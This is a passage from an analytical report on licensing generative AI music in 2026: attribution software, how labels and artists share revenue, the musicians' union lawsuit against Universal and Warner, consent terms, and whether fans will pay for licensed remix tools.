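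Modrzejewski and colleagues left open the question of what creators are owed. Even a perfect estimate of each recording's influence would not settle it, because a recording can shape thousands of tracks slightly or one track a great deal.

### What Sureel and STIM do

A start-up called Sureel measures influence while the developer trains the model. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, its software learns "static attribution vectors", lists of numbers that help it estimate each recording's influence on an output as a percentage. The developer therefore doesn't have to retrain the model repeatedly. But the method is proprietary, so a musician who doubts a figure can't easily check it.

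The developer also has to install Sureel's attribution software before training starts, so it can't show whose work shaped the models that Suno and Udio had already built. Suno could have used such software when it trained v6 from scratch, but it does not appear to have said whether it did.

STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 music creators, made Sureel's software a condition of its AI training license. Members have to opt in, register their works with Sureel and distribute the music through a STIM subsidiary, Cora Music. The license covers recordings and compositions. A developer pays a fee that depends partly on how many works it uses and how large its business is, plus a share of revenue from the model and the music it generates. STIM had not disclosed that share. Its first licensee, a start-up called Songfox, was a pilot project.

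STIM's license has an unusually protective term: it covers only one version of a model, so the developer needs another license to train the next version. The developer may distribute generated music through subscription services but needs further licenses for television, radio, advertising and films. These requirements give STIM's members more chances to renegotiate, but the paperwork may be a burden for a start-up that updates its model every few months.

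On June 10, 2026, Warner agreed to buy Sureel for an undisclosed price. *The AI Music Briefing #6* (Wieduwilt, 2026) reported that Sureel would remain a separate platform and keep serving AI companies and Warner's rivals. Sureel's registry already held millions of pieces of music.

The purchase could lead more companies to use Sureel, since Warner can ask its AI licensees to install it. Owning Sureel also gives Warner a conflict of interest. If several labels used Sureel to divide $50 million, a change in the method that raised Warner's share by one percentage point would give Warner another $500,000. There is no evidence that Warner plans to make such a change, but its competitors will probably want an independent audit before they rely on the results.

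Wieduwilt, who writes a music industry newsletter, was skeptical for a more practical reason. He wrote that attribution technology "still breaks under real use" and that missing credits already leave royalties unclaimed. Sureel may work out that a 1974 recording influenced a new track, but paying the bassist on that recording still requires knowing who it was.

### What the labels have promised

Warner has made the clearest promise. Its chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff in September 2026 that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. He called this new income "creation-based" and expected it to grow as Spotify, Udio, Klay and Stability AI launched their own products. Axios did not report a percentage.

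Suno leaves that percentage to its partners. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that Suno would share part of its revenue with them from the day it launched v6, and that the partners were "responsible for figuring out how to distribute that capital." Under Suno's terms of service, rights holders may also collect money when customers' tracks appear on other platforms. A Warner singer's share therefore depends on two formulas, one between Suno and Warner and one inside Warner, and neither is public.

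Universal has been less clear about Udio, particularly about the money Udio paid for past copying. It announced that the new licenses would provide "further revenue opportunities" for its artists and songwriters "in addition to" the legal settlement. Bloomberg Law took this to mean that the settlement would also compensate artists. Universal's wording is consistent with that reading but doesn't confirm it.

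Settlement money is also harder to divide than subscription revenue. Udio's new service can record which songs fans choose, but nobody kept such a record when Udio trained its old model. Universal could divide the money among the recordings Udio copied, either equally or by their popularity on streaming services. It could also give a small payment to all its artists, including those whose work Udio never used.

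Music Business Worldwide reported that Universal's artists were about to receive a nine-figure sum from the company's sale of Spotify shares, and that analysts called this "leakage". The payment is a useful precedent for artists who want part of an AI settlement, but the word "leakage" suggests that some investors would prefer Universal to keep such money.

### How much AI money there is

The labels have mostly described their AI income to investors in general terms, with few figures. In October 2025 Grainge said Universal's AI partnerships would create "new and significant sources of future revenue", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has a new YouTube deal that includes guardrails around AI*. On an earnings call in early 2026, Warner's finance chief, Armin Zerza, said Suno's payments would vary with consumption and would bring "material top and bottom line growth" from Warner's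 2027 financial year, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno’s revenue opportunity* reported. That year began in October 2026, so Warner had not yet reported a full quarter of it by early December.

Suppose Suno took in $300 million a year, close to its reported recurring revenue in February, and gave 20% to its partners. If Warner received two-thirds of that, it would get $40 million, which is less than 1% of its annual revenue of more than $6 billion. Growth from this source would probably be "material" only if Suno paid a much larger share or grew quickly, and it may do either.

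AI licenses also leave artists better off only if they bring in more money than AI tracks take away in streaming income. Universal's Michael Nash told investors that the company's share of the recorded music market in 2025 was its highest since 2013, despite a large number of AI uploads. This suggests Universal is doing well compared with other record companies, but if AI tracks took listeners from every label equally, the labels' relative shares would stay the same while all their artists earned less.

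### What the musicians' union says it is owed

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) represents tens of thousands of professional musicians in North America, including many who play on other people's records. On June 5, 2026, it sued Universal and Warner in a New York federal court for licensing its members' recordings to Udio, and in Warner's case also to Suno, without paying the musicians.

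The American Federation of Musicians relies on its contract with the record companies, the Sound Recording Labor Agreement. The union's *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) quotes Article 21(a), which applies when a company uses a recording made since January 1954 "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The company must then pay the musicians what they would have earned for recording the music for that purpose, under the union agreement that covers that kind of work. For example, a label that puts an old pop record in a film must pay the musicians the rate in the union's film agreement. For a few uses, such as video games, the contract instead sets the payment as a percentage of the label's licensing income.

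The union argues that training an AI model on a recording, and generating new tracks from it, is a new use of this kind. It wants damages, in an amount to be set at trial, and says the contract covers thousands of the licensed recordings. It can't name them because the labels haven't told it which ones they licensed. The union says this failure to tell it is itself a breach, because Article 21(a) also requires a company to report each new use and identify the recording, its performers and the company receiving it.

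### Why the labels say they owe nothing yet

Warner Music Group (2026) told the judge in a July letter that no union agreement sets a rate for AI, so Article 21, which borrows its rates from other agreements, has "nothing to point to". Warner also said that musicians own no copyright in the recordings and that no clause gives them part of a legal settlement. The labels and the union are already negotiating their next contract, with AI as a main topic, and Warner accused the union of trying to use the court to gain leverage in those talks.

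On August 5, Universal made much the same argument when it asked the court to dismiss the case. The union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, had conceded at a July 21 hearing that the contract contains no rate for AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit*. Judge Edgardo Ramos asked the labels why they shouldn't pay the people who made the music, but he compared the dispute to the one over sampling in rap, which unions, artists and labels eventually settled through negotiation.

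The judge summarized Universal's position as accepting that the contract requires it to work out with the union or the artists how they will benefit. Universal's lawyer, Orin Snyder, called that "precisely correct". The union could use Snyder's answer in negotiations even if it loses in court.

The union replied on September 4 that the clause has more than one reasonable meaning, which should be enough to avoid dismissal. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* described several further arguments, including that the contract already has a rate for sampling, which covers copying part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. The union had also argued that AI tracks may be streamed or used in films, and that these uses have their own rates.

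The sampling argument fits remixes much better than training. If a fan keeps the original drums and changes everything else, the new track contains the drummer's performance. The argument seems a poor fit for training because the model learns from a recording but doesn't have to reproduce any of it.

The union also pointed to the history of the contract's video game rates. Warner's lawyer had told the judge that the labels and the union added those rates after a dispute over whether an existing agreement applied. That history supports the union's view that a use can be in dispute before it has a rate. It also helps the labels, because the two sides settled that dispute by bargaining.

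The labels have the simpler argument on payment, because a court would have to find a rate that the union admits is not written down. The union's claim about notice looks stronger. The labels say they have to report a new use only if another agreement sets a payment for it. The union answers that a company's failure to report a use would then shield it from liability for that failure. If the union won only on notice, no one would be paid, but the union would learn whose work the labels had licensed.

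### Where the case stands

Judge Ramos has paused the exchange of evidence and encouraged the two sides to keep bargaining. The last briefs were due on September 11, and he does not appear to have ruled by early December. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) pointed out that the labels might have to disclose their AI licenses if the case goes ahead. The court could limit who reads them.

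Houghton also wrote that labels keep 100% of the proceeds from these deals, a claim the evidence does not fully support. Kyncl has promised artists and songwriters a share of Suno's subscriptions. His note, as Axios reported it, does not mention session musicians, on whose behalf the union is suing.

The bargaining has also been difficult. The old contract expired on January 31, 2026, and the parties extended its rates to July 31, according to the Toronto Musicians' Association's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement*. On July 27 the union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces collective bargaining law. The NLRB's *Warner Records, Inc., Atlantic Recording Corp., Sony Music Entertainment, UMG Recordings, Inc* (2026) lists the accusation as refusal to furnish information. Unlike the lawsuit, the charge names Sony, which has not settled with Suno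 or Udio.

ElevenLabs is not part of the case, but in its July complaint the union also mentions future deals between Universal and "similar AI music services". Universal announced its ElevenLabs license the day before the last briefs were due. If the union wins, it could make the same claim about that license. If it loses, session musicians' share of the planned platform will depend on the next contract.

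### Secret terms

The Music Artists Coalition, an advocacy group for artists and songwriters, wants consent, compensation and clarity from AI deals. Jordan Bromley, a board member and also a partner at Manatt, said the group was "cautiously optimistic but insistent on details." In an analysis, Manatt suggested that artists ask how often they will receive statements, how they could audit them, and whether they will learn how often people use their songs. These are sensible questions, though the firm represents people in the music business and has an interest in their asking them.

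Universal replied to the union's suit that its licenses ensure artists and songwriters are compensated, which doesn't answer the request for details. Warner told the court that its AI license terms were sensitive, and a label has a reason to hide its prices from the next AI company it negotiates with. But a label could still publish the percentage it passes on to artists without revealing anything about the price.

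In some smaller arrangements, artists already know what percentage they will receive. The distributor Symphonic, which licensed music to the AI start-up Sonilo in November 2026, pays artists 80% of the net AI income it collects under its standard program, according to Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026). Symphonic guarantees no minimum, so its artists will receive very little if the license fee is very small. The musician Grimes has let people use an AI version of her voice since 2023 in return for half of the recording royalties from commercial releases.

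Knowing the percentage is also of limited use if nobody can prove that an AI company used a recording. In April 2026 the French Senate unanimously passed a bill under which AI companies would be presumed to have trained on copyrighted works unless they showed otherwise, Wieduwilt reported. The National Assembly then left the bill off its June agenda.

### What counts as consent?

Symphonic also shows how little control an artist may have after opting in. The choice covers the artist's entire account, so artists can't offer some songs and withhold others, and they can't freely change their minds during their distribution agreement. Licenses Symphonic has already granted can continue after an artist leaves, and a developer can't simply remove a song from a model that has learned from it. AI companies can argue that they need some certainty before spending millions on training. STIM's rule of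 one license per model version is a reasonable compromise, because the developer can keep the model it has built but needs a new license for the next one.

Artists on a major label may have even less say than independent ones. Universal has promised to seek its artists' consent for some AI uses, but that promise is a company policy it could change, not a contract term an artist could enforce.

Songs with several contributors raise a different problem because, as Hypebot noted, someone who used a sample or a rented beat may not have the right to approve AI training on their own. A service could require every contributor to agree, but this would quickly shrink its catalog. If each contributor independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, a song with two contributors would have an 81% chance of full approval, and a song with six would have a 53% chance.

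Letting the lead artist decide would make many more songs available, but a co-writer might hear their lyrics in a version they hate. A service could also let a majority decide and pay the others anyway, though copyright law may require their permission. Each of these rules is defensible, but contributors need to know which one applies before they sign.

### What ElevenLabs and Universal have answered

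ElevenLabs and Universal promised voluntary participation and fair compensation but gave no formula. Other deals show how much detail they could have included.

| Question | ElevenLabs and Universal | Another deal |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage does the artist get? | Not disclosed | Symphonic passes on 80% of net income |
| Can artists choose individual songs? | Not disclosed | Symphonic's program covers the whole account |
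| Does permission expire? | The license is "multi-year"; artists' own terms are not disclosed | STIM's license covers one version of a model |
| What happens if a song has several owners? | Not disclosed | Kobalt offered only songs whose composition rights it fully controlled and whose recording Merlin had cleared |
| Do session musicians get a share? | Not disclosed | The union is suing over the Udio and Suno licenses |

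Artists with famous songs are in the best position to find out how the share is worked out. The planned platform needs their music to attract fans, and if joining really is voluntary, they can refuse until they have seen the formula. A guitarist who played on the same record probably won't be asked to join, and so won't have that leverage.

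## Will fans use licensed remix services?

Artists will earn little from remixes if few fans want to make them, whatever formula the labels choose. Angelo described the licenses as "a bet that allowing fans to play with the tech may demystify it." For that bet to succeed, people have to want to alter songs they know, enough of them have to pay, and the experience has to change how they see AI music. There is some evidence that fans like altered versions of songs, but little yet that they will pay for a tool to make them, and almost none that using one changes their opinion of AI music.

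### What fans could use by December 2026

Most of the licensed services don't appear to have opened.

| Service | Status in early December 2026 | Price | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | Open since September 2024 | Unclear | Universal licensed its catalog in August 2026 but gave no date for adding it |
| ElevenMusic | Open since April 2026 | Free, or $9.99 a month for more songs | More than 4,000 artists at launch, mostly independent or little known |
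| Starstruck (Udio) | No sign of a launch | Two subscription tiers, prices not announced | Universal, Warner, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe |
| Spotify's remix tool | Planned for early 2027 | Perhaps $4 to $5 a month on top of Premium | Universal, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe |
| Klay | No sign of a launch | Subscription, price not announced | Universal, Sony and Warner |
| ElevenLabs' planned platform | In development | Not announced | Universal |

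Udio is the closest to missing a deadline. Udio and Universal promised a new service for 2026, and Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, demonstrated the app, Starstruck, to Kobalt's members in a private webinar in April. Hu reported in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* that it would launch "later this year", which left Udio less than a month.

Starstruck will let users pick a song and an artist, then change the recording's style, have another artist's voice cover the song, keep the words but replace the music, or write new lyrics for an artist's voice to sing. Each tier will cap the number of creations a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. Udio's older app cost $10 or $30 a month, which may be a rough guide to Starstruck's price.

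Spotify never announced a launch date, so it isn't late. Its co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said in August that some users would get a research preview first and that the full tool would launch "when it's ready", Music Business Worldwide reported. Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner in late October, but Söderström had said it could launch without deals with all the major labels.

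Usage data from Hook and ElevenMusic could already show how often fans remix songs when a licensed app lets them, but neither company appears to have published any.

### Do people want to alter songs they know?

Fans already post remixes and covers of their favorite songs all over TikTok and YouTube, often without paying anyone. This shows that people enjoy hearing altered versions, but a few enthusiasts can supply a very large audience. Spotify's plan allows for that. Paying subscribers will make the remixes and all Spotify users will be able to hear them free, according to WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*

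More than half of consumers are interested in some form of audio modification, according to MIDiA Research's *Gen AI music and audio modification Data snapshot*, which draws on a survey from early 2026. That is encouraging for the labels, but "some form" could include simply slowing a song down. Expressing interest in a survey also doesn't commit anyone to using a remix service.

Far fewer people use AI music tools. Hu cites an April 2026 MIDiA report that put monthly use of music generators at 6% of consumers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. These users are unusually keen music fans.

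| | Users of AI music generators | Average consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a music subscription | 68% | 36% |
| Go to concerts | 45% | 19% |
| Buy artists' merchandise | 41% | 13% |

Hu took this as a sign of an engaged niche market, and it does suggest that the most likely customers already spend money on music. It doesn't show that AI tools made them bigger fans, since people who love music are probably more willing to try new music software.

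### What listeners say about AI songs

Surveys about AI music are mostly discouraging. The research company Luminate found that net interest in AI's use in making music fell from -13% in May 2025 to -20% in November, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Net interest is normally the share of people who are more interested minus the share who are less interested. The decline was especially notable among the youngest listeners, whom the makers of a remix app would presumably want to attract.

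In another Luminate survey, 24% of US respondents were comfortable with AI creating an original song and 45% were uncomfortable, according to RouteNote's *Are listeners ready for AI music*. RouteNote doubted that listeners would care enough about the licensed services to use them, let alone subscribe.

Someone who dislikes the idea of a song written by AI may still enjoy an AI reggae version of a song they love. A survey by the consulting firm Bain found that 62% of US listeners resisted music made entirely by AI but were more accepting of AI as a tool for human artists. *Bain Report Finds Most Listeners Don't Want Purely AI Music*, which reports the survey, adds in its headline that listeners "Love an AI Remix", but its key points are about AI helping artists with ideas, lyrics and instrument sounds. A fan remix is different because the artist agrees to it in advance but has no part in making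 it.

### Many uploads, few plays

People are uploading AI songs much faster than others are listening to them. In April 2026, the streaming service Deezer received about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of its daily uploads, and by July the share had passed half. Its rival Tidal announced in November that it would delete 27 million AI songs and reject about 80,000 new ones a day (Rogerson, 2026, *‘Bye AI music’: Tidal announces full ban on AI-generated songs*).

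Universal and Believe both put AI music at less than 0.5% of listening. Universal's Michael Nash told investors in early 2026 that the loss of royalties to AI tracks was "not a material issue". The ten biggest AI acts of 2025 ranked between 7,049th and 92,141st in the world, according to Wieduwilt's *UMG told investors AI music is “not a material issue”*. Both companies had reason to reassure investors or clients. But Universal also had a reason to make AI music look more threatening, because it is suing Suno for copying its recordings to train AI models, and evidence of harm to its market would weaken Suno's fair use defense. A lobbying group whose partners include Suno seized on Nash's statement within days.

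Some gap between uploads and plays is to be expected, because a new track competes with every song already on the service. Most human musicians' uploads probably get few plays too. Streaming services also limit the exposure of some AI music. Hypebot reported in October that Spotify had excluded 50 million low-quality AI tracks from its recommendations.

Rogerson also reported Deezer's finding that 57% of people have AI songs in their playlists. This figure is compatible with AI songs making up only 0.5% of listening. If one saved song in 200 were AI-made, a random collection of about 170 songs would have a 57% chance of containing at least one. Many of these people may not know they have AI songs.

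The labels can use AI songs' low share of listening to argue that fans want artists, not generic AI songs, and that AI tools should therefore be built around artists. They seem right about what fans want, but their conclusion about the tools is still a guess, because plays of tracks by unknown AI acts are a poor guide to how many people would play a new version of a famous song.

### Why Suno's subscribers are weak evidence

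Suno's 2 million paying subscribers show that many people will pay every month to make music with AI. But most of them are making new songs rather than remixes, and they can download the results to send to friends or release.

A remix customer gets much less than a Suno customer. On Starstruck, the remix stays in the app, and the recording will belong to whoever holds the participating artist's rights, such as the label. The customer is paying to play with a song they love, which may be enough for some people.

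Sanchez's remark that more than 90% of Udio's users ask for the style of a favorite artist or song is more relevant. But a new song in a singer's style is different from an altered version of an old one, and he was promoting a product built on this demand. Suno may soon provide better evidence. It also plans paid fan remixes, according to The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026), and if it offers them alongside new songs, it will be able to see which its customers prefer.

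### Would they pay every month?

The most specific forecast is that 7% to 8% of Spotify's US subscribers could take the remix add-on by the end of 2028. Sharma (2026) attributes this estimate to Ian Moore, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, in *Spotify could make Premium subscribers pay $5 more a month*. Sharma thought it suggested the tool might appeal to only a small fraction of subscribers.

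Moore's forecast is ambitious. Of every 1,000 consumers in MIDiA's figures, 360 pay for a music subscription, 60 use an AI music generator each month, and about 41 do both. About 11% of music subscribers therefore already use these tools, many of which are presumably free. Moore's estimate would require Spotify's US subscribers to pay for one particular tool at roughly two-thirds that rate. AI music may well become more popular by 2028, but interest was falling in Luminate's surveys.

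If Moore is right, the revenue could be substantial. Spotify has more than 290 million paying subscribers worldwide. If 7.5% of them paid $4.50 a month, about 22 million people would bring in nearly $1.2 billion a year before Spotify paid rights holders. Moore's forecast covers only the United States, so applying it worldwide is generous.

Hu doubts that a monthly fee suits fans, whose interest rises around an album or a tour and then drops. Someone who remixes songs only in the month of a new album and the month of a concert would pay $54 a year at $4.50 a month, or $27 for each month of use. They would probably cancel in between. Those cancellations would hurt Spotify less than Udio, because Spotify's customers keep their main subscription and can easily add the tool again.

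Tim Ingham of Music Business Worldwide raised a similar objection with Sanchez. Ingham could imagine making his mother a birthday song in the style of Frank Sinatra, but he wasn't sure that people would subscribe to a novelty. Sanchez answered that people had said the same of Instagram filters, and that users had seen perhaps 5% of what the technology could do. He also argued that people return to a song they like far more often than to an AI-generated image. That is a fair point about good songs, but it is harder to know whether fans will make remixes worth replaying.

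### Too few stars and too few places to share

A remix service is much less useful if the songs people want are missing. If only one popular song in five were available, a fan who looked for five favorites would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of them, and a fan who wanted to mash up two particular songs would have only a 4% chance of finding both.

Spotify has found it harder to recruit current stars than some veteran acts, the *Financial Times* reported. Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, told *The Hollywood Reporter* that she would never use AI in her music and called this a "hard line". She was talking about making her own records, so she might still let fans remix them, but that seems unlikely.

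Söderström says Spotify wants as many artists as possible but doesn't expect to have them all. He makes a good argument that older acts in particular can benefit, because artists from the 1980s or 1990s used to have to hope that another artist would remix or cover their songs, and now their fans can do it. But if older artists are much more likely than young stars to join, the first remix services will have their best selection in music that younger fans may know least.

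Universal and Udio say they need a closed service to persuade artists to join. Hu objects that fans make remixes largely to post them and watch other people react. She points to Udio's web app, where the most popular tracks get about 100 plays a month, while Suno's top tracks regularly pass 200,000 on Suno alone. The lack of downloads probably explains only part of the difference, because Suno is much larger and Udio has been putting its effort into Starstruck. Neither figure includes licensed remixes of famous songs, which people might visit a closed service to hear.

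Spotify may avoid much of this problem because a fan's friends are often already on Spotify. A remix could reach millions of people without leaving the service. Hook avoids it by letting fans post clips on social media when the artist allows it.

Free remixes elsewhere will remain strong competition. The labels can pay artists, and Spotify's remixes will link to the original song, but most fans probably won't pay $5 a month for either reason. A licensed tool has to be easier to use, sound better, or include voices that fans can't get elsewhere. The labels can also press social networks to remove unlicensed versions, but removing fans' tributes to singers may alienate potential customers.

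### Does using the tools change people's minds?

The demystifying effect Angelo described is plausible. A fan who turns a ballad into a dance track can hear what the software changed and what it kept. If the app also explains that the singer agreed and gets paid, AI may seem more like a new instrument and less like a replacement for the singer.

But fans may be more disturbed than they expected when they hear a convincing imitation of a favorite singer perform words the singer never saw. People can also enjoy remixing songs while objecting to AI acts on the charts.

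No public study appears to have followed people before and after they used a licensed remix tool. Interest fell over the period of Luminate's surveys even as AI songs became much more common, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to make people like AI music. But most respondents had probably heard or read about AI songs without making one. Comparing users with everyone else wouldn't show whether using a tool changes people's opinions, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it.

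Spotify could use its research preview to test whether using the remix tool improves people's opinions of AI. It could choose at random which interested subscribers get the tool, survey both groups before and after, and compare how their opinions change. Universal can make money from remixes even if nobody's opinion of AI improves.

### ElevenLabs would arrive after several rivals

If Spotify keeps to its plan, it will probably open its remix tool before ElevenLabs opens its planned platform. Both will have licenses from Universal, as do Udio, Hook and Klay, so ElevenLabs can't rely on Universal's catalog to distinguish it. ElevenLabs will also have to persuade people to visit a new service, while Spotify can add its tool to an app they already use.

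ElevenLabs' best chance is probably voices, since speech is its main business. People might pay a few dollars for a birthday version of a hit without wanting a subscription, which would suit the irregular habits Hu describes. Even if Universal forbids downloads, ElevenLabs would need to offer at least a listening link so that buyers could share the song with the person it was made for.

Launching after Spotify has some advantages for ElevenLabs. Spotify and Universal are doing the slow work of explaining remix tools to artists, and Spotify's launch will show how much fans are willing to pay. But an artist who joins Spotify's tool may still refuse ElevenLabs. Believe's artists, for example, first say whether they want to hear about AI programs at all, then decide separately whether to join Spotify's.

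Unlike outsiders, ElevenLabs can also see how many ElevenMusic listeners remix a track and how many come back to make another. These numbers may understate demand for a service with Universal's hits, since most of ElevenMusic's artists are little known and people have less reason to remix a song they have only just heard.
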